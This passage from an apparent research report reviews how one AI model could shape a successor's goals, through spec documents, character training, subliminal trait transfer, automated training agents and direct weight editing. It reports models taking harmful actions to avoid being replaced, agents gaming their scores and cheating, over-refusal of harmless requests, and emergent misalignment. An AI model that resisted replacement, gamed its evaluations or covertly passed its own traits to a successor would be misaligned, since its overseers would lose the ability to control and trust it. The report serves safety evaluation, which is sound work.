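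Someone who inspected only the cheese conversations could not have predicted which value each model would learn. Anyone evaluating a predecessor's work therefore needs a record of every training stage, not just the last. The experiment's design would also suit a test of goal transmission, because it holds the examples constant and changes only the reasons.

The main safety experiment used a harder test, in which an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They compared training on documents and then chat examples with a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, an existing method in which the training examples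 include written reasoning about the spec.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents cut harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B from 48% to 5%. With Qwen3-32B, the baseline had already removed most of the harmful behaviour, which left less for the documents to improve. The chat examples were single exchanges and did not resemble the email task, so the models had to generalise. But the documents covered the motives that the test was designed to provoke, so the result does not show that documents about one subject improve behaviour in unrelated ones.

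Documents also reduced the number of chat examples needed. The researchers varied the chat data from 1,250 to 80,000 samples while holding the documents at 41 million tokens. With documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less chat data to reach a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times less without written reasoning and 10 times less with it. With written reasoning and the largest amounts of chat data, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents, and both versions scored close to zero on the test. This comparison used one training seed.

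The content of the spec mattered too. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two expanded versions, one that added explanations and one that added more detailed subrules of equal length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping the models from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. A predecessor writing documents for its successor would probably do better to explain why summaries help readers as well as list when to write one.

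The predecessor also has to choose when in training to introduce the documents. Readers of *Model Spec Midtraining* argued that they should come before a model has any sense of what it is, because a model that already has one may treat them as instructions about how to appear. One of the researchers replied that the method normally starts from a base model, as in the cheese experiment, but that the email experiment used models that had already learned to follow instructions. The low rate of harmful actions in the email experiment is encouraging for a predecessor whose successor is already post-trained, but it doesn't rule out that the models were treating the documents as instructions about how to appear.

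### Training a whole character

A chosen goal may be one part of a wider character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of a method AI companies use to shape an assistant's manner and apparent values. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B with 11 characters, including humorous, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

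They first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, the model to be trained, answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then trained the student with DPO, using the larger model's answers as preferred and the student's own as rejected. They trained rank-64 adapters with β = 0.1, a separate penalty for drift at each token, and an imitation loss on the preferred answers at a tenth of full weight.

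The student then produced its own training data for a second stage. It wrote 10,000 answers to prompts asking it to reflect on its character, for example by writing its own biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts strengthened the character and added details that were not in the constitution. In a test with a written target goal, such unspecified details could count as side effects.

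To measure the change, the researchers offered a model two random traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge identify the trait from the reply. They used 25,000 of these choices to calculate a chess-style rating for each trait. They did not ask the models to describe themselves, because such reports agree poorly with how people perceive an assistant. Training raised the ratings of desired traits and lowered those of opposing ones. It also made the three models' rankings more alike, and their average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Scores on common benchmarks of general ability hardly changed.

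The trained characters also held up better than those produced by system prompts or activation steering under prompts designed to break them. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, which is a weakness because it may have detected traits more readily when they were expressed in its own style. A test of goal transmission should use a judge that was not used in the training.

The procedure would suit a predecessor well, because the predecessor could act as the teacher, with its goal in a prompt, and use the successor's original answers as the rejected ones. The three trained models gave similar results, which suggests that the method does not depend much on the successor's model family, at least among small models.

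### Predicting which other values will move

Since training on one value can change others, it would help to know in advance which ones. *May research note* (2026), a post on mapping the values of language models, tried to predict this for nine rules, such as not telling white lies, not using stereotypes and not exploiting users' psychological weaknesses. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Olmo-2-7B-SFT on each rule, and tested every copy on all nine. They calculated

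M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(∅, j)) / (1 − a(∅, j))

where a(i, j) is how often the copy trained on rule i followed rule j when it conflicted with another value, and a(∅, j) is how often the original model did. If the original followed a rule in 40% of cases and the trained copy in 70%, M is 0.5, because training closed half of the gap to perfect compliance.

They used the model's activations to predict the changes that training would produce. For each rule, they averaged the difference between the model's activations when its answers followed the rule and when they broke it. This gave one direction per rule, called a persona vector. They then measured how closely each pair of directions aligned. Over the 72 pairs of different rules, this similarity had a correlation of about 0.32 with the changes that training produced. Comparing the meanings of the rules' written descriptions predicted the changes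 less well.

Repeating the training on different splits of the data gave a correlation of about 0.8, so the changes were fairly repeatable. Training another model and using its results as the prediction gave about 0.63, which the researchers treat as a realistic ceiling. A correlation of 0.32 is about half that. If the 72 pairs were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5, but they come from only nine trained copies, so the true uncertainty is larger. The best predictor also used the same style of prompt as the test, which may have raised its correlation.

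A predecessor could use such vectors to decide which side effects to check first, but they can't yet replace the checks. Running the planned training on a smaller or cheaper model may predict the side effects better.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of a broad side effect comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its responses were misaligned, compared with none from the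 original GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not produce this broad misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flawed examples, say for a class. Only the apparent reason for writing the insecure code had changed. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the intent it perceives behind the answers. This fits with the cheese experiment, where changing the stated reasons also changed what the model learned from identical examples.

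The effect occurs with more than one data set and more than one company's training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so it doesn't require the post-training that commercial models receive. According to the overview of earlier work in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), it can also arise in reinforcement learning, even from rewards with no harmful content.

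A model trained only to write insecure code can become malicious in general. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training finds the broad solution (being malicious in general) more easily than the narrow one (only writing insecure code). They also found that training on different narrow data sets moved models' activations in nearly the same direction. Other researchers have identified a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthens and that later becomes active on unrelated questions.

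Stopping early does not seem to help. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code could be distinguished by their general alignment from those trained on secure code, while they were still improving at the coding task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find one that taught the model only the narrow task. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. Changing the data is more promising. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broader misalignment appeared.

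Training a successor to like summaries is unlikely to make it malicious, since nearly all the data sets that have had that effect contain harmful or careless answers. But the same tendency towards broad solutions could turn a preference for closing summaries into a habit of over-explaining everything. Tests for side effects should therefore include questions in the format of the training data as well as ordinary chat. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a code format, and some appeared unaffected until the researchers used that format.

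### Which layers to train

Weight access lets a predecessor choose which of the successor's layers to change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this choice in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or flatter users in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour in others, such as DIY repairs.

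When they trained all the layers, the two rates followed an approximately straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain, q is the rate in the other domain, a and b are constants for that pair of domains, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2). A larger slope b means that q rises faster as p rises. The line fitted closely for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, with models from different families lying near the same one. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were good for flattery, explaining 94% of the variation in a typical case, and weaker for unsafe advice, at 67%.

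The usual ways of restraining training had little effect on the slope. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted it by no more than 0.13. These settings mostly reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour by making the model learn less of it. Other researchers, whom Betley and colleagues cite, have even produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter.

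Training only three consecutive layers had a larger effect. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 for the earliest three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. If the intercept a is −1 for both lines, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 62% of the time after early-layer training and 41% after late-layer training. For a model that gives unsafe medical advice 16% of the time, the order reverses, with 5% after early-layer training and 9% after late-layer training. Late-layer training therefore limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well, as Mukherjee and colleagues also report.

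Unlike unsafe advice, flattery spread to other domains almost completely, whichever layers were trained. Nobody has shown whether a preference for summaries would spread like flattery or like unsafe advice, so a predecessor would have to try both early and late layers.

Containing side effects also conflicts with installing a goal. Training only the late layers may limit how far the intended behavior generalizes to new situations, along with unwanted behavior. If the successor adds summaries to reports but not to letters or manuals, the choice of layers could be one reason.

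### When a predecessor trains on its own outputs

When a predecessor teaches its successor by example, it usually writes the examples itself, which makes subliminal learning possible. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports subliminal learning in the owl experiment and also with more worrying traits and more ordinary data.

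In one experiment, a teacher model, a GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, wrote step-by-step solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions that a judge model rated as harmless, and fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 on them. This student gave misaligned answers to about 8% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote number sequences instead, the figure was about 10%. Traits seem to weaken but not disappear when passed on this way. Betley and colleagues measured a rate of roughly 50% when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code directly, though the questions were not in quite the same format.

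The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights, or from weights that produce very similar behaviour. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably pass their preferences to each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly confirmed that they share an initialisation.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights w. Let f(w) be a model's output on some input, and let g be the gradient of f. Training moves the teacher by a small step εu, so its output becomes approximately f(w) + ε(g·u). The student, still at w, takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step points along ε(g·u)g. Its inner product with the teacher's direction u is ε(g·u)², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore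 moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the models started from different weights, the student's step would depend mainly on the difference between their original outputs, and hardly at all on the teacher's new trait.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the teacher took its step to reduce some loss, a sufficiently small imitation step by the student reduces the same loss, unless the two steps are exactly at right angles. The theorem assumes single small steps and access to the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. It also doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. The theorem can therefore be true even if one recent paper is right that LoRA is responsible for the effects seen in language models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a small image classifier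 did learn from its teacher's unrelated outputs without LoRA.

In that classifier, first training the student to imitate the teacher's original outputs partly restored the effect between models with different starting weights. Developers often train one model to imitate another, so the effect may still occur to some extent in a successor with a new architecture.

If a predecessor and successor descend from the same base model, any data the predecessor writes may make the successor more like the predecessor, including in traits that nobody named in the target goal. This can make the installation of the goal look more precise than the written examples alone would achieve, and it can add side effects. Cloud and colleagues don't yet know which complex traits can pass this way, or whether later training on harmless data would remove them.

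Researchers can check whether the predecessor's traits are passing to the successor through the training data by using two parts of the test design, the prompt control and a successor with a different architecture. In their prompt control, Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the model's preferences did not change. Having a model from a different family rewrite the training data might reduce the transfer, though that should be tested too. Limiting the predecessor to data-only access will not prevent the transfer, because the predecessor can pass on its traits just by writing the data.

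## How well AI agents run training jobs

AI agents can already choose a training method, write the code, train a model and improve on the result if someone gives them a score to raise. Several studies from 2026 measured how well they do this. Most gave the agent the same access a model would have if it ran its successor's training jobs. But people chose the goal, which was usually to remove a known fault.

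Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. Each team of agents worked on one of ten faults in a small open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination and obeying jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

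### The research loop

Four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to known methods. Five researcher agents then worked on the fault in parallel. In each round, an agent read the guide and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before training. Monitoring models checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and sent the weights to a separate evaluator for scoring. It shared the result with the other agents and started the next round in a fresh session, with notes on what it had tried. Each team stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if its scores levelled off. Together the teams proposed 1,601 methods.

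The agents could use almost any technique, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO and activation steering. They could not train on test questions, or on answers written by themselves or by any larger model. They knew which benchmarks (standard tests) counted towards their score and how the untrained model had done on each, but they never saw the questions. For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark on a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read.

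### The closed fraction

For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculated

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A result of 0 means no change, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative result means that training made the model worse. The measure of how training on one rule affects another, in the previous section, has the same form.

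Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. To find it, multiply the k fractions together and take the k-th root. Here is an invented example:

| Benchmark | Baseline | After training | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean is (0.50 × 0.50 × 0.10)^(1/3), or about 0.29, while the ordinary average is 0.37. If training had left the score on benchmark C at 0.50, the ordinary average would still be 0.33, but the geometric mean would be zero. A method therefore has to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

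This requirement mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that measure the same fault. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods had almost no average effect on the tests they had not been scored on. A test of whether a predecessor can install a preference for closing summaries should likewise score reports, letters and manuals separately and combine the results with a geometric mean.

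The closed fraction is unreliable when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 0.9 and 200 questions, chance can move a score by about 4 points either way, which is 40% of the remaining gap. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks with baselines between 0.05 and 0.9.

### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The figure was lowest for sycophancy. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

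Chen and colleagues also applied the method selected for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the gain held. A predecessor could therefore develop a method on a small model before using any of its budget on the successor.

A further test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models again did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, but the methods at the top of the leaderboard were not clearly the best. Petri's judge rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher numbers worse. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison for only two faults, with four methods each,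 but it still gives evaluators a reason to test several versions of a successor, since the version the predecessor ranks first may have gained its last few points only on the practice score.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each team of agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' work in technical AI safety, proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop each one. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

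Anthropic's headline figures for deception are that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. These figures exaggerate the difference because the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all the human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. The results are good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but weak evidence that they have more expertise in model training than people do. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. A test of expertise would need to give people the same budget for training and trying again.

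The agents did not seem to need a person to choose their starting point, though. Chen and colleagues gave the agents one of the human ideas to start from in 30 further runs, which ended with about the same scores as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

### Side effects that the checks could miss

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten main runs. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. If training had no effect on this ability, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The true probability is somewhat higher because some runs share a baseline measurement, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

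The methods passed because the check was not very sensitive. It rejected a model only if the 95% interval for its score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so the two separate only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check can miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Testing the difference between the two scores directly would detect a drop of about 9 points with the same questions. Comparing the models question by question, as Gisler and colleagues did with favourite animals, would usually detect even smaller drops.

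The instruction-following scores do not support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes work "without degrading capabilities". A revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

Two longer runs revealed a different side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and tried to correct ten faults at once. This time a method also failed if it increased such refusals. On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring method that passed every check reached 21.6 on a scale where 100 would mean fully closing every gap. The highest-scoring method overall reached 48.0, but the model it produced refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for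 69 of the 73 rejections.

A predecessor could raise a score for closing summaries in the same way, by making its successor end everything it writes with a summary. The test should therefore include texts that need no summary, such as a two-line message, and subtract points when the successor adds one.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 trajectories (2.4%) for attempted cheating. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a method. In most of the flagged cases, the agent scored an unchanged model again to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from a flagged trajectory.

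### How much the choice of method adds

One experiment gives direct evidence on whether weight access achieves more than data-only access. Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model, but limited what the agents could choose.

| What the agents could choose | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Public data, unchanged, for supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% |
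| Any permitted data, for supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, with KL self-distillation allowed as well | 18.7% |
| Any permitted data and any method | 26.4% |

In KL self-distillation, the model learns to match the output probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself. The agents with full freedom often made that version by steering the model's activations away from sycophancy, then trained the unsteered model to match it so that the improvement remained when the steering stopped.

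The agents in the first two rows had close to data-only access, and they closed less than a quarter of the gap that the unrestricted agents closed. However, each row comes from a single run on one fault. The rules also prevented the agents from writing training answers themselves, which a predecessor with data-only access could normally do, so the experiment probably understates what well-written data can achieve.

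### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

The trial closest to a predecessor shaping its successor had a much better result with data alone. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The checkpoint had received some supervised training on data relevant to alignment, but not most of the alignment training Anthropic gives its released models.

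Sonnet had to correct all ten faults together, and its solutions were scored on Petri conversations. A solution failed if it made any of the faults significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used only about 2,400 training examples, which Sonnet built from simple templates and public data sets.

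Sonnet could create data but could not propose new training methods. Chen and colleagues say this limit kept each round cheap and fast, and do not present it as a safety measure. In this report's terms, Sonnet had data-only access with a lot of feedback. Seeing a score and trying again more than 50 times may have mattered more than any choice of training objective would have. The starting point may also have helped, since a large model that has already had some alignment training might need only a few examples to strengthen what it has learned. Neither explanation has been tested yet, because nobody has repeated the trial with a free choice of methods or with a single attempt.

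The small gap between 65% and 72% does not show that Sonnet nearly matched Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet worked to raise this score, and Chen and colleagues reported its best attempt, which tends to overstate the result. Anthropic's training also has to address many problems outside the ten faults, such as political bias. For the same reason, Anthropic's claim that Sonnet's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure compares a narrow job with a broad one. The revised paper adds that the finding does not directly apply to alignment overall.

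Even with those reservations, the trial is the best evidence so far that a model can broadly change the behaviour of a slightly stronger one. It also used a frontier developer's own model, while most other evidence comes from models small enough to train on a single chip.

### How far agents are from expert post-training

Turning a base model into a useful assistant is a much larger job than correcting one fault. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do it when they start with no code, data or recipe. Each agent had ten hours on one H100, an older data-centre chip, to raise a small base model's score on one benchmark. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, science and health advice.

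| Model tested | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 7.5% |
| Base model with a few worked examples in its prompt | 18.1% |
| Base model trained by the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% |
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

If the developers' versions count as the optimum, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and those versions. Much of this gain may come from answering in the right format. Base models often lose points for answers in the wrong form, and a few examples in the prompt raise their average to 18.1% without any training. The agent's average was about three times that of the base models without examples, but only about 5 points above this prompt control.

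Agents did far better when the target was narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling (writing correct commands for other software), compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The agent only had to train for function calling, while Google had to build a model for general use. Installing one written goal is also a narrow target, so this result may be a better guide than the overall average to what a predecessor could do.

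Agents have improved quickly at this work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The 23.2% result dates from March 2026, so the best agents today probably do better. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* tracks the benchmark's public leaderboard.

Low scores did not always reflect a lack of skill. Several agents stopped long before their ten hours were up, some typically after only two or three. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool and 7.7% with an open-source alternative. Researchers who test a predecessor should try more than one set of tools before they conclude that it can't install a goal.

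An agent that stops early may not be reluctant to do the task. The agents in PostTrainBench had no obvious reason to resist, and they still left much of their time unused. A fair measure of effort would compare how long a predecessor works on the target goal with how long it works on an equally difficult task unrelated to goals.

Rank and colleagues also found rule-breaking, and the agent with the highest score had the most violations, in 12 of its 84 runs.

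### Methods that stop working on another model

A method that works on one model may fail on another, which is a problem for a predecessor that practises on a substitute for its successor. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that starts from one example of unsafe behaviour. It writes new prompts likely to provoke the same behaviour, along with harmless counterparts, and then fine-tunes the model to respond well to both. The agent always uses supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, but it chooses the settings and data mixture and revises them after each run.

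On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent reduced the rate of sycophantic answers on an established outside test from 68% to 42%, with almost no loss on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B was much easier to damage. Fixed settings that suited Qwen cut Llama's score on one of those two tests from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by devoting 85% of the training data to ordinary examples, but that left little data for correcting sycophancy, and the rate fell by only slightly more than 2 percentage points. Here, a predecessor that can change the settings and see the effects has a clear advantage over one that hands a data set to fixed code.

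The experiment also shows why a predecessor should not write its own final test. The trained Qwen model gave sycophantic answers 5.3% of the time on questions that the agent had generated and set aside, but still 42% of the time on the outside test.

Transfer was a problem in an earlier study of automated researchers too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. In the main task, the strong model had to learn which of two chat answers people prefer, using only the weak model's unreliable judgements. The score was

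performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "student" is the strong model's accuracy after this training, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. After five days and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. People could see their results and try again in this comparison, which makes it fairer than the one with 28 researchers. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, could submit as many answers as they liked and sometimes gamed the score. By the end, the test set had in effect become a practice set.

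Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over well to mathematics, where it scored 0.94, but less well to coding, where it scored 0.47. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. They tried only one method and suspect that they did not adapt it well enough. Still, the methods in this study were developed on a single data set, while those that later held up on larger models had to improve several benchmarks at once. A predecessor that practises on a small model would be wise to use more than one model and several kinds of question.

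### From correcting faults to installing a goal

In all of these studies, people chose the target and gave the agent a score to track its progress. None of the agents had to work out what its own goals were, and none of the experiments tested whether an agent would try to pass those goals on. The faults were also well known. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed one published technique. A preference for closing summaries has no such literature, although general methods such as DPO should apply to it with little change.

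The main study banned agents from training models on the agents' own answers, which makes it less like a predecessor passing on its traits. The ban ruled out the simplest method, in which the agent writes examples for the successor to imitate. Of the methods the agents used, 74% relied on text that the model being trained had generated. This is evidence that an agent can change another model's behaviour without copying its own. The ban also removes the most likely path for subliminal learning. Researchers could run the same test with and without the ban to measure how much imitation adds.

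Anthropic has released the code for its research loop, and a test of goal transmission could build on it. Researchers would replace the fault with a written target goal and add control groups. They would also need to train the finished successor further on unrelated tasks and score it again. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning, which a real successor would probably go through before release.

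## Editing selected weights

A predecessor with weight access can change its successor without training it. In model editing, it calculates a change to one or a few weight matrices and adds it to them. Researchers developed the method to change single facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Installing a goal this way is much harder, although AI models have recently become better at editing weights.

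### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part that ends in a weight matrix W. The model multiplies W by a vector of neuron activations, k, and adds the result, Wk, to its running representation of the text. We can read k as a key (roughly, "this text is about the Eiffel Tower") and Wk as the value stored under it (information about the tower). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can work as this kind of key-value memory.

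Before changing a fact, an editor has to find where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues did this with causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its intermediate activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Those activations were mostly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

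Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one of these matrices:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the key for the subject, and v is the new value. ROME uses gradient descent to find v, the layer output that makes the model most likely to give the new answer. C is the average of xxᵀ over the keys x that occur in ordinary text, where ᵀ turns a column into a row, so C reflects which keys are common. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the edited layer returns exactly the new value.

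The edit also changes the layer's output for any other input x, by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx. Only inputs for which that number is zero stay the same. For example, let W and C both be the two-dimensional identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1,0) and v = (0,1). Then Λ = (−1,1), and the edited layer does the following:

| Input | Output before | Output after |
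|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited key | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (0,1), no overlap with the key | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,1), partial overlap | (1,1) | (0,2) |

The change to (1,1) is unintended and happens because (1,1) contains the edited key. In a real model, C shifts the edit away from common keys, which reduces but does not eliminate the total disturbance to ordinary text.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and in one direction only. In Meng and colleagues' example, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. ROME also leaves a recognisable trace, because the matrix it adds to the weights is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the edited layer from this property. An evaluator could use that technique to check a predecessor's log of its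 edits.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed

MEMIT, which followed later in 2022, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. But edits accumulate, and each can disturb other information stored in the model. *AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this. It collects keys whose values should stay the same and allows only weight changes that give zero when multiplied by any of those keys (changes in the keys' "null space").

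In the two-dimensional example, protecting one input changes the layer's output for another. Suppose the editor keeps (1,1) unchanged and still sends (1,0) to (0,1). Since (0,1) is (1,1) minus (1,0), the layer must now send it to (1,1) minus (0,1), which is (1,0). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has far more room to avoid such conflicts, but the same arithmetic applies to any input that is a linear combination of edited and protected keys.

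### Editing along a direction

ROME needs a particular key. An editor can instead choose a direction in the model's activations and change how strongly a layer writes along it, whatever the input. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edit is

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

where rᵀWx measures how far the layer's output for input x points along r. With α = 0.5 that part of the output grows by half, with α = −0.05 it shrinks by 5%, and with α = −1 it disappears. The rest of the output does not change. The editor usually finds r from a difference in average activations, as with persona vectors.

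The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study could use edits like this. For instance, to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, an agent can compare the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, and amplify the direction in which they differ. The edit strengthens that direction whenever the layer writes it, so it can also increase refusals of harmless requests, which disqualified many of the agents' methods.

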